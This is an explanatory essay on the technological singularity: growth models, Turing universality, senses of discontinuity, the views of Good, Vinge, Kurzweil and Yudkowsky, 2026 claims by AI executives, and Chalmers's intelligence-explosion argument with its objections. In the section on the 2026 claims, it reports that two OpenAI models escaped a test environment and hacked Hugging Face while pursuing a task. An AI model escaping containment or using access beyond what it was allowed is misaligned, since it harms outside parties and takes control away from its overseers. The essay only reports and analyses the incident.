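# The Technological Singularity: Discontinuity in Computation, Forecast or Hope of Survival

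## Singularity, universal computer and discontinuity defined

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives change so fast, or so radical, that earlier patterns of history stop holding. In the usual account, people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine designs a better one, and so on. The statistician I. J. Good called this runaway process an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, later popularized the word "singularity". Recursive self-improvement is the process in which an AI system helps build a more capable successor, which does the same in turn. The supposed result is superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain.

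Beyond that core, the word has no settled meaning. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine uses of it in the literature, so people who argue about the singularity may only be using the word differently. Some writers mean only that technology grows ever faster. Others mean almost the opposite, the moment when accelerating progress starts to slow down. Another use is progress that becomes infinite at a finite date, though Sandberg knew of few people, if any, who thought that plausible.

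### The parts of a singularity claim

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad borrows an analysis of singularity claims from a 2012 collection edited by Amnon Eden and colleagues. On this analysis, a singularity claim is a claim that a specified quantity will undergo accelerated growth and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

The quantity Thorstad uses is the general intelligence of artificial agents. Other writers have chosen different quantities, and Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, mentions computations per second per dollar, economic output and the rate at which energy flows through a system. The choice matters because general intelligence, unlike computations per second per dollar, has no agreed unit, so "a thousand times more intelligent" means little without a scale.

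"Accelerated" is also ambiguous. A quantity that grows from 1 to 2 in one year and from 2 to 4 in the next is accelerating in absolute terms, because it adds one unit and then two, but its relative growth is steady at 100 percent a year. Thorstad notes that growth rates usually refer to relative growth. In that sense, exponential growth, which is growth by a fixed percentage a year, does not count as accelerating. His statement of the singularity hypothesis still allows prolonged exponential growth, as well as faster kinds.

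Thorstad takes the discontinuity to be a point after which human destiny rests with artificial agents. If things go well, they help everyone move into digital form by uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer by copying the brain's structure. If things go badly, they could make humanity extinct or irrelevant. The philosopher David Chalmers has in mind a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

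Someone can accept the growth without accepting a discontinuity, so the discontinuity needs a separate argument. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to rank superintelligence above the earlier arrivals of complex systems in cosmic history.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

The main kinds of growth are easiest to tell apart by their doubling times. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Logistic growth starts out looking exponential, but doublings take longer as the quantity nears a ceiling, and eventually it stops doubling.

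The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and double in the first ten years. The hyperbolic one reaches infinity at year 20, and the logistic one has a ceiling of 10.

| Growth | Years from 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | From 8 to 16 | Size at year 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3.7 |
| Hyperbolic | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 20 |
| Logistic | 10 | 12.1 | 22.1 | never | 3.4 |

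At year 5, the same three quantities are 1.41, 1.33 and 1.43. With ordinary measurement error, nobody could tell from the early record which curve it followed.

The hyperbolic quantity reaches infinity because its doubling times have a finite sum. Doubling times of 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 years and so on add up to 20 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 20. Doubling times can keep getting shorter without having a finite sum. If they were 10 years divided by one, two, three, four and so on (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 years), their sum would grow without limit and the quantity would never reach infinity.

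Thorstad stresses how strong the hyperbolic assumption is. Exponential growth takes almost 350 years to multiply a quantity by a thousand at 2 percent a year, and twenty years if the quantity doubles every two years. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hyperbolic model of an intelligence explosion, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

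### Turing machines and the universal computer

Growth curves describe how much of something there is, not whether one machine can do things that another never could. The theory for that second question dates from 1936, when the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite list of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule specifies what to print, which way to move and which state to enter next.

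One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* prints 0 1 0 1 forever. Blank squares count as 0, and the machine really uses only two rules:

- In state 1, looking at 0: print 0, move right, go to state 2.
- In state 2, looking at 0: print 1, move right, go to state 1.

Turing's great step was to write such rules down as text that another machine could handle. In his code, a state is the letter D followed by as many A's as the state's number, and a symbol is D followed by some number of C's. State 1 is DA, state 2 is DAA, the symbol 0 is D and the symbol 1 is DC. The rule for state 2 is then DAA D DC R DA, where R means "move right".

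A second machine's tape holds the coded rules at one end and, on the rest, a running record of what the first machine would be doing. If the record shows the first machine in state 2, reading a 0, the second machine marks that pair, DAA D, and goes back through the rules, comparing letter by letter, until it finds the one that begins DAA D. It marks the remainder of that rule, DC R DA. Then it copies out a fresh record with a 1 printed, the head one square further right and the state changed to 1, and starts again. The second machine only compares, marks, copies and erases letters, yet it reproduces the first machine's behaviour step by step. Given a different set of coded rules, it will imitate a different machine.

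That second machine is a universal computer, which means it can carry out any computation another computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. A laptop is one, if we ignore its limited memory.

Universality determines what a machine can eventually compute, but not how quickly. Turing's definition allows unlimited tape and as many steps as the computation needs, and some functions that are computable in this sense would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

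The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever can be calculated by a step-by-step procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), such a procedure has a finite number of exact instructions, gives its result in a finite number of steps, can in principle be carried out by a person with pencil and paper, and requires no insight or ingenuity from that person. The claim is a thesis rather than a theorem because "insight" and "ingenuity" are informal notions, and the logician Emil Post thought it needed continual verification. It is also narrower than often assumed, because Turing was describing clerks doing sums by rote. Whether everything a brain does is computation of this sort is a further question.

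### Four senses of "discontinuity"

People who expect a singularity have different kinds of break in mind, some of them incompatible, so four senses of the term need separating. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), gave the example of someone who describes 2099 by extending today's curve of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts the view that nobody can predict anything after such AI arrives.

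**Finite-time blow-up** is growth whose formula reaches infinity at a definite date, which is the strict mathematical sense of a singularity. The best-known example is the hyperbolic model of world population that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960, which reached infinity in 2026. That year is nearly over, and population growth has slowed instead. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

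Infinity can't be measured, so evidence for a singularity has to come from the growth leading up to it. A long run of doublings, each shorter than the last by about the same proportion, is evidence for a blow-up, but it is evidence against one if the doublings stop getting shorter. Even a good run supports the formula only over the range measured. It seems sensible to treat such singularities as idealisations, as do the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes. In their account, the infinity is never reached, but its position on the curve signals that the system is about to start behaving differently.

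A **trend break** is a jump in level, or a lasting change in growth rate, that the earlier trend would not have predicted. It does not require any quantity to become infinite. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. By that measure, nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. They did not clearly improve the energy released per dollar, so a break in one quantity may not appear in a related one. Printing changed a growth rate, with the doubling time of book production falling from 104 years to 43.

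Whether a trend has a break can depend on the curve one assumes. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) discusses the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship that seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Using warships as a stand-in for large ships generally, and assuming linear or exponential growth, she puts it some 400 years ahead of its time. But warship growth had been closer to a hyperbola that reached infinity in the late 1860s, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Growth did not continue along that curve, and on many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build a bigger ship. The curve therefore has to be chosen before the event. Later measurements are evidence of a trend break if they fall far outside every reasonable extension of the earlier ones, and evidence against it if a single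 plausible curve fits both.

A singularity can mean a **limit of prediction**, a point beyond which present models of the world give no useful forecast. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described a point "where our models must be discarded". He added in his slides for a *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that a singularity is "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

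Weather forecasting has a limit of this kind. Tiny errors in a forecast's starting conditions grow into large differences in the weather, which is the "butterfly effect" that *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) looks for in AI weather models. The traditional limit of about two weeks comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's work in the 1960s, and *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) extends it considerably. The atmosphere itself doesn't change when a forecast reaches the limit. The limit depends as much on the forecaster's measurements and models as on the atmosphere, so it can shift when they improve. It also depends on what is being forecast. Forecasters can predict that July in London will be warmer than January, even though they can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day three months from now.

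Evidence for such a limit would be that forecasts past the point, made by many people using different methods, do no better than a crude baseline such as the seasonal average. A forecast written down in advance that reliably beats the baseline would be evidence against it. Forecasts past a singularity can be scored only afterwards. The closest test available beforehand is whether forecasts over a fixed span, say five years, are getting worse.

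A **difference in kind** is a new ability that the older system could not match even with unlimited time and memory. The machine that prints 0 1 0 1 will never print anything else, however much time and tape it has. A universal machine can add or sort numbers once somebody writes the program on its tape. Vinge drew a similar contrast with animals, asking whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. He evidently thought not. His answer is an intuition, since nobody has run the experiment, whereas the digit printer's limits follow from its rules.

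Showing a difference in kind requires a proof that the older system must fail at a task, however much time and memory it has. Demonstrating that it can do the task slowly, perhaps by imitating the newer system one step at a time, is evidence against such a difference. Neither a missed deadline nor a higher test score settles the question. Writers on the singularity often use "difference in kind" much more loosely, for any future that would seem very strange to us.

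Difference in kind is the only one of the four that is a claim about computation itself. It allows unlimited time and memory, as Turing's definition of what is computable does. Two universal computers cannot differ in this way, because each can compute anything the other can. Blow-ups and trend breaks are claims about the shape of a curve. They apply to people, ships and bombs as well as to microchips, and the test is the same when the quantity is computing power.

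Limits of prediction usually come from poor measurements or poor models, but computation has a limit of its own. Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol, even given all the machine's rules. Many individual machines, including the digit printer, are still easy to predict.

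## How the main advocates described the singularity

Turing, who proved that no general method can predict every machine, said in a 1951 lecture that once machines could think, they would probably soon surpass people, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He reasoned that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Neither reason involves machines designing better machines, and he gave no date. If thinking machines stayed at the human level for generations, that would be evidence against his prediction. Even if he was right, machines could overtake people through smooth progress, without a discontinuity.

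### Von Neumann and Good

The word "singularity" comes from a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann that his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958, the year after von Neumann died. They had discussed the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" in human history, after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

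In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function's values come arbitrarily close to every number, however close one gets to the point. A quantity that simply climbs to infinity does not do this. If von Neumann meant the term in this sense, he had in mind something like a limit of prediction rather than growth to infinity in a finite time. This reading may put too much weight on two words from someone else's memory of a conversation.

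Later advocates disagreed about what the remark meant. Vinge, who quotes it, thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman intellect. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil took it to mean that progress is exponential, although "ever-accelerating" progress need not be. In Ulam's account, von Neumann gave no date and named no quantity, so it is hard to think of evidence that would show him wrong.

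Good proposed a specific cause. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he inferred that such a machine could design even better ones, leading to an intelligence explosion. He said the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

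In the terms of the previous section, this is a trend break, although Good drew no curve and did not call it a singularity. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that does not refute his argument, because he derived the explosion from the machine's abilities, not from the date it would be built. The argument would be refuted if an ultraintelligent machine's successors were hardly better than itself, but nobody can test this until such a machine exists.

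### Vinge and the failure of prediction

Vinge applied von Neumann's term to the mechanism Good had described. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

He was less strict about where the intelligence would come from. Besides AI, he listed computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers close enough to make the users superhuman, and biological improvements to the brain. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building a mind from nothing. He wrote that even in 1993, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He evidently did not think that such people had brought on the singularity, so he meant something other than high test scores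 by superhuman.

Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that the change would be sudden. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to test solutions in the real world. People solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can simulate solutions in their heads. He thought machines that ran such simulations even faster would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. He also thought the decisive event might surprise even the researchers who caused it, and wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" later.

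He also distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is a human-equivalent mind running faster, from a "strongly" superhuman one, which has something more than speed, though he found it hard to say what. This is the closest he came to claiming that superhuman minds would differ in kind from human ones. He thought much speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the best guesses about life after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

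For Vinge, the discontinuity was mainly a limit on prediction. As evidence he cited other science-fiction writers, who had once set their galactic empires millions of years in the future but now found that careful extrapolation led to something unknowable quite soon. Their difficulty is evidence about what writers could imagine. Vinge still discussed human extinction and very long lives as possible outcomes, so he did not treat the limit as total.

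Vernor Vinge based his date for the singularity on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He used the trend to date the arrival of superhuman intelligence but did not extend it beyond that point.

Vinge, unusually for an advocate, also described what would happen if the singularity never came. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody had managed to automate the design work needed for further improvement. The world would have very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up", and the result would be both a golden age and an end of progress.

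The singularity might never happen if the brain is a far more powerful computer than most people assumed. At a 1992 workshop on machine thinking, most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do much more computing than that estimate allowed, in which case existing hardware might have been ten billion times too weak.

### Kurzweil's smooth curve

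In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and its effects so deep that human life is irreversibly transformed. In his account, people merge with machines rather than being left behind by them. Eventually no distinction remains between the two, and people can live for as long as they want.

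Kurzweil attributes the singularity to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the subject of an essay he published in 2001. He argues that evolution, first biological and then technological, uses the products of each stage to create the next, so the process speeds up. He predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, a date he got by extrapolating computing power. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

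Kurzweil's best-known figure is that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Counting the first decade at twice the 2000 rate, the second at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times for the tenth gives 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly within each decade, the total is closer to 15,000. The exact number hardly matters, because there is no agreed way to measure "a year of progress" and so nobody could check it.

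This growth, however steep, is not a finite-time blow-up. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would still be finite, and at the end of the book he denied that computation, memory or any other measurable quantity would become infinite. He put the capacity of the universe at about 10<sup>90</sup> calculations per second. He added that if intelligence could spread to other universes, it might eventually exceed any finite level, as a mathematical function does at a singularity. The comparison is loose, because even a quantity that grows by one unit a year eventually exceeds any finite level, whereas a blow-up exceeds every finite level before a definite date.

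Kurzweil argued that change would appear to rupture history, at least to people who had not enhanced themselves. The discontinuity then depends on the observer, and someone whose mind sped up along with the technology would see none.

He also wrote of a "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable and then explosive. An exponential curve has no such point, and the apparent knee moves to a later date if the chart's vertical axis covers a larger range.

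In Kurzweil's parable, lily pads on a lake double every few days, and the owner goes on holiday when they cover less than 1 percent of it. Seven doublings later, with no change in the growth rate, they cover the whole lake and his fish are dead. The parable suggests that smooth exponential growth can have sudden effects if it crosses a threshold that matters, in this case full coverage of the lake. Applying this to the singularity requires naming the threshold, and human-level AI is the obvious candidate.

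Kurzweil's predictions are easier to check than those of the other advocates because he forecasts smooth curves and gives dates. If computing stopped getting cheaper for a decade, or if 2029 ended without human-level AI, that would be strong evidence against his view. He also predicted that in the 2020s nanotechnology would produce devices that could make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials.

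His view has not changed much. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he described AI as a way for people to expand who they are, and expected that expansion to be exponential.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 Yudkowsky was tired of people conflating these ideas. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he divided the discussion into three schools and identified a core claim and a stronger claim for each.

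| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can date new inventions fairly precisely | Kurzweil, the futurist John Smart |
| Event horizon | Smarter-than-human minds will make the future far weirder than most science fiction | Only an equally smart mind could know what they will do, so the future after them is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
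| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can improve intelligence further, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges to superhuman levels before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

The three core claims support each other, and Vinge more or less held them all. He used a hardware trend to predict when the singularity would happen, Good's feedback loop to explain its speed, and the event horizon to describe what lay beyond it.

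The strong claims contradict each other. Extending today's curve of computing power to 2099 is incompatible with both the strong intelligence-explosion claim and the strong event-horizon claim. Yudkowsky argued that once the researchers are machines, progress runs at the speed of transistors rather than neurons, so the old curve should be far too low. The strong event-horizon claim also conflicts with the intelligence-explosion claim, because if nothing is predictable after smarter-than-human minds appear, nobody can say that they will quickly make themselves smarter still.

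"Absolutely unpredictable" is probably too strong. Yudkowsky illustrated the claim with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, saying that you would have to play at its level to know where it would move. But a spectator who could not predict any of its moves could still have bet safely on it to beat a beginner. Similarly, someone might be unable to say what a superintelligence would invent and still expect it to achieve most of its goals.

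The strong intelligence-explosion claim depends on how many further improvements each improvement triggers on average. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to nine more in total and the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 improvements and the process keeps growing. Good argues that the loop exists, but his argument does not establish whether the average is above or below 1. Yudkowsky himself called the subject an open problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a later paper that starts from Good's argument.

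### The claims that it has begun

All these writers placed the singularity in the future, but Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said it had already begun. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* on 10 June 2025, adding that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be. According to fasterplease, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, he had in mind several feedback loops in which AI improves research, research yields better AI and robots, and these build the infrastructure for more powerful AI.

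Others soon made similar announcements. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later became Altman's rival, posted in January 2026 that we had entered the singularity. He also posted that month that 2026 was its year, according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told an audience in May that humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity. A few hours later he told Semafor that the singularity, as he interpreted the word, "means the era that we're in". Hassabis had real developments in mind, such as AI agents that were starting to work and faster progress in parts of science and mathematics. But if the singularity is defined as the present era, no evidence could show that it hasn't arrived.

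Altman went further in July, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) reported the remark alongside a security breach that OpenAI had disclosed days earlier, in which two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman also described the transition as part of one exponential curve with no single decisive tipping point.

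The breach was a poor test of the claim. Brian Jackson, an analyst interviewed for *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), pointed out that the models were pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the fullest case in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. In the text, published two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he described the singularity as a period in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He believed that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it had begun.

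Clark argued that for half a century countries had employed more and more researchers while each researcher produced less, and that AI could now reverse this trend. He cited AI's part in solving old mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed from scratch with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. Anthropic's own researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years, though the amount of code can grow much faster than the number of discoveries.

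Clark also presented a scenario that can be checked against economic data. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, the American economy in this scenario grows from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, or roughly 9 percent a year. Growth that fast would be a sharp break from the trend, but Anthropic's economists had modelled it as an extreme case, so slower growth would not refute him.

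Businesspeople outside the AI companies have also taken up the word. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. By their figures, which Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity*, new sign-ups rose 50 percent in a year, the biggest jump in Stripe's history, and the typical new customer was earning 50 percent more than the typical new customer a year earlier. These numbers suggest a trend break in the founding of online businesses, but they are little evidence of superhuman intelligence. The Collisons called the term fuzzy and perhaps overworked.

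### Whether the word still means the same

Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the singularity. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he went through the older definitions and found that AI met none of them. He wrote before Clark's lecture, which did include a definition, and before October's results in mathematics, a field where AI is already producing results faster than people can absorb them. That month OpenAI published 722 AI-generated papers on more than 370 open problems, and Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or even years to work through them.

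That fits Clark's definition much better than Good's, because Good's machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity and today's systems are uneven. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but notes that AI systems do not keep learning as they work. He compares them to a brilliant recruit for whom every day is the first day on the job.

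The feedback loop is incomplete too. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that in August 2026 people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. This is consistent with Clark's forecast in May, when he gave about a 60 percent chance that an AI would train a more powerful successor with no human involved by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He therefore dates the start of the singularity before the event that Good thought would set off the intelligence explosion.

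Clark quoted Vinge, including the line about discarding our models, but then forecast faster science and presented an economic scenario for 2030, both of which rely on present models. He kept Vinge's idea of acceleration but dropped most of the unpredictability.

Altman describes a single exponential without a tipping point, which is closest to Kurzweil's smooth curve, but Kurzweil's singularity includes a merger of people with machines and is nineteen years away. The meaning of "event horizon" has also changed. Yudkowsky used it for a limit on prediction. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, uses it for the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Bostrom uses it for a point of no return, which a traveller falling into a black hole would cross without noticing. It is easy to claim that we have crossed a threshold nobody can notice, because everyday life would look the same either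 way.

In 2026, the word "singularity" mostly refers to a period of fast, AI-driven change that has already started. It used to mean the arrival of superhuman intelligence. The newer claim is weaker than Good's or Vinge's and more likely to be true. It is close to von Neumann's remark about accelerating progress, which Vinge thought had missed the essential part, the creation of such an intelligence.

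The number of people making the claim adds little support. Clark is talking about the pace of science, the Collisons about new businesses and Hassabis about an era, so they are not confirming one another. Most of them also sell AI, and Clark describes himself as both a narrator of AI progress and one of the people causing it. His colleague Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has access to the same company records and, Axios reports, prefers the term "the AI exponential", though the two men may well agree on every fact. We can find out whether each claim is true only by measuring research, growth and the machines themselves.

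## The intelligence-explosion argument and its objections

Good set out the intelligence explosion in a few sentences and left most of his assumptions unstated. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned them into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. With the time limits he suggests, the argument runs as follows:

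1. People will create AI within centuries, absent defeaters.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow within decades, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow within decades, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ within centuries, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban on AI research, and a machine's lack of interest in building a successor. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because doing so would make his conclusion trivially true. If machines tried to design better machines but were not clever enough, the argument would fail, because a lack of ability is not a defeater.

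### Human-level AI

One argument for human-level AI starts with the premise that the brain is a machine, meaning that its parts follow physical laws. If people can simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce a person's behaviour, the simulation is AI. Philosophers such as John Searle object that a simulated brain might not understand anything. Chalmers avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, because a machine with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

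Another argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce intelligence faster. The obvious objection is that evolution may have been lucky. Our existence can't rule this out, because any species able to ask the question would live on a planet where intelligence had evolved, however rare that is. In *Introduction*, which opens a collection of commentaries on Chalmers's paper, Awret (2012) reports that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom answered this objection partly with cases of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar traits. They concluded that human-level intelligence is not exceedingly improbable on a planet like ours.

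Today's AI came from machine learning, which Chalmers listed as another possible route. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. The general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 outdo the average person at many kinds of written work, though their performance is uneven. They have made the argument's first premise much easier to accept.

### From AI to AI+

The next step depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because people cannot easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy of an average brain would still have only average intelligence. Chalmers thought machine learning probably is extendible,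 because people should soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and extend the training.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway growth would follow. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives six objections to it. Walsh asked why better learning algorithms should come soon, when existing ones often plateau and no amount of tweaking improves them further. Awret reports that another AI researcher, Drew McDermott, similarly thought hardware breakthroughs too irregular to count on.

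The past decade favours Chalmers on this point. Walsh himself observed that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had advanced mainly through more data and larger networks. Developers have since made the networks larger still and added new stages of training, and the models have kept improving. In parts of mathematics they now produce results that specialists had tried and failed to find. Machine learning has therefore proved extendible over a long range, although nobody has yet used it to build a machine that beats the best people at everything.

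### The proportionality thesis

Good's reasoning is meant to supply the last step, from AI+ to AI++. Suppose the best machine people can build is 10 percent more intelligent than they are. Chalmers assumes, in what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The new machine is then 1.1 times as good a designer as its makers, so it can build one with 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times human intelligence. That machine can build one with 1.33 times human intelligence, and the 49th machine in the series is more than 100 times as intelligent as a person. If that is enough to count as superintelligence, AI+ leads to AI++.

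Good's premise that a more intelligent machine can design a better one is too weak on its own to give an explosion. Chalmers considers an endless series of machines whose gains in intelligence shrink from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would, but none is ever more than about 21 percent above the human starting point.

In the example above, the thesis has to hold for only about fifty generations of one type of machine, not forever or for every possible machine. Chalmers offers little evidence that it would. He suggests that Turing invented the computer, while an average person would have invented nothing important, because of a relatively small difference in design ability.

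Thorstad rejects the example for two reasons. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that returns stay high for dozens of generations. Second, it equates intelligence with design ability, although many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design such a machine. Both criticisms seem right. The proportionality thesis is an assumption, and the argument does not work without it.

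### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Thorstad also gives reasons to think the thesis false over the long run. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind them fell eighteenfold.

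Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find no matter who is looking, so the problem would remain even if AI were a better researcher. But falling research productivity doesn't stop progress if research effort grows fast enough, as it did during the four decades in which chips kept improving. In an intelligence explosion, effort would grow by itself, because each generation of machines would be a larger or more capable research staff. The argument therefore depends on whether effort would grow faster than difficulty, and answering that requires quantitative estimates.

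Walsh also raised the objection of diminishing returns. If a machine starts with an intelligence of 1 and its successors add a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, none of them ever reaches 2. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answered all six of Walsh's objections. On this one, he pointed out that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually passes any number. He is right about the mathematics, but growth without limit may still be far too slow to be an explosion. This sum would take about 10<sup>43</sup> generations to reach 100, which at one generation per second is vastly longer than the age of the universe.

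Another objection is that bottlenecks limit self-improvement. If nine-tenths of a program's running time can be eliminated and the rest can't be reduced, the program can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad thinks recursive self-improvement has many such fixed parts, including mining materials, building factories and generating power. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017), a technology writer, uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He points out that cells take time to grow however clever the biologist is, and that physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider.

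Testing takes time even when the product is software. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, imagines an early AI that needs 10,000 computers to run and tests 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea takes ten hours of training and two hours of tests. Running the trials one after another would take 1.4 years, and the AI is too big to run many copies at once. Hertling, a novelist who does expect a singularity, concludes that it won't arrive overnight.

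Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) offer a possible answer to the bottleneck objection. They argue that people tend to underestimate the likelihood of outcomes that can come about in many ways, and that an intelligence explosion is one of these. An AI short of chips, for example, might look for better algorithms, but this helps only if such algorithms exist and can be found quickly. Bottlenecks remain one of the strongest objections, and AI companies face them today because people still choose the research goals and check the results. But a bottleneck that limited research to ten times its old speed would allow enormous change. It would count more against the claim Thorstad criticizes, that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, than against a large trend break.

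Thorstad also cites how little intelligence computers have gained from better hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance. Even Kurzweil told Kelly that each new level of AI takes exponentially more complexity than the one before.

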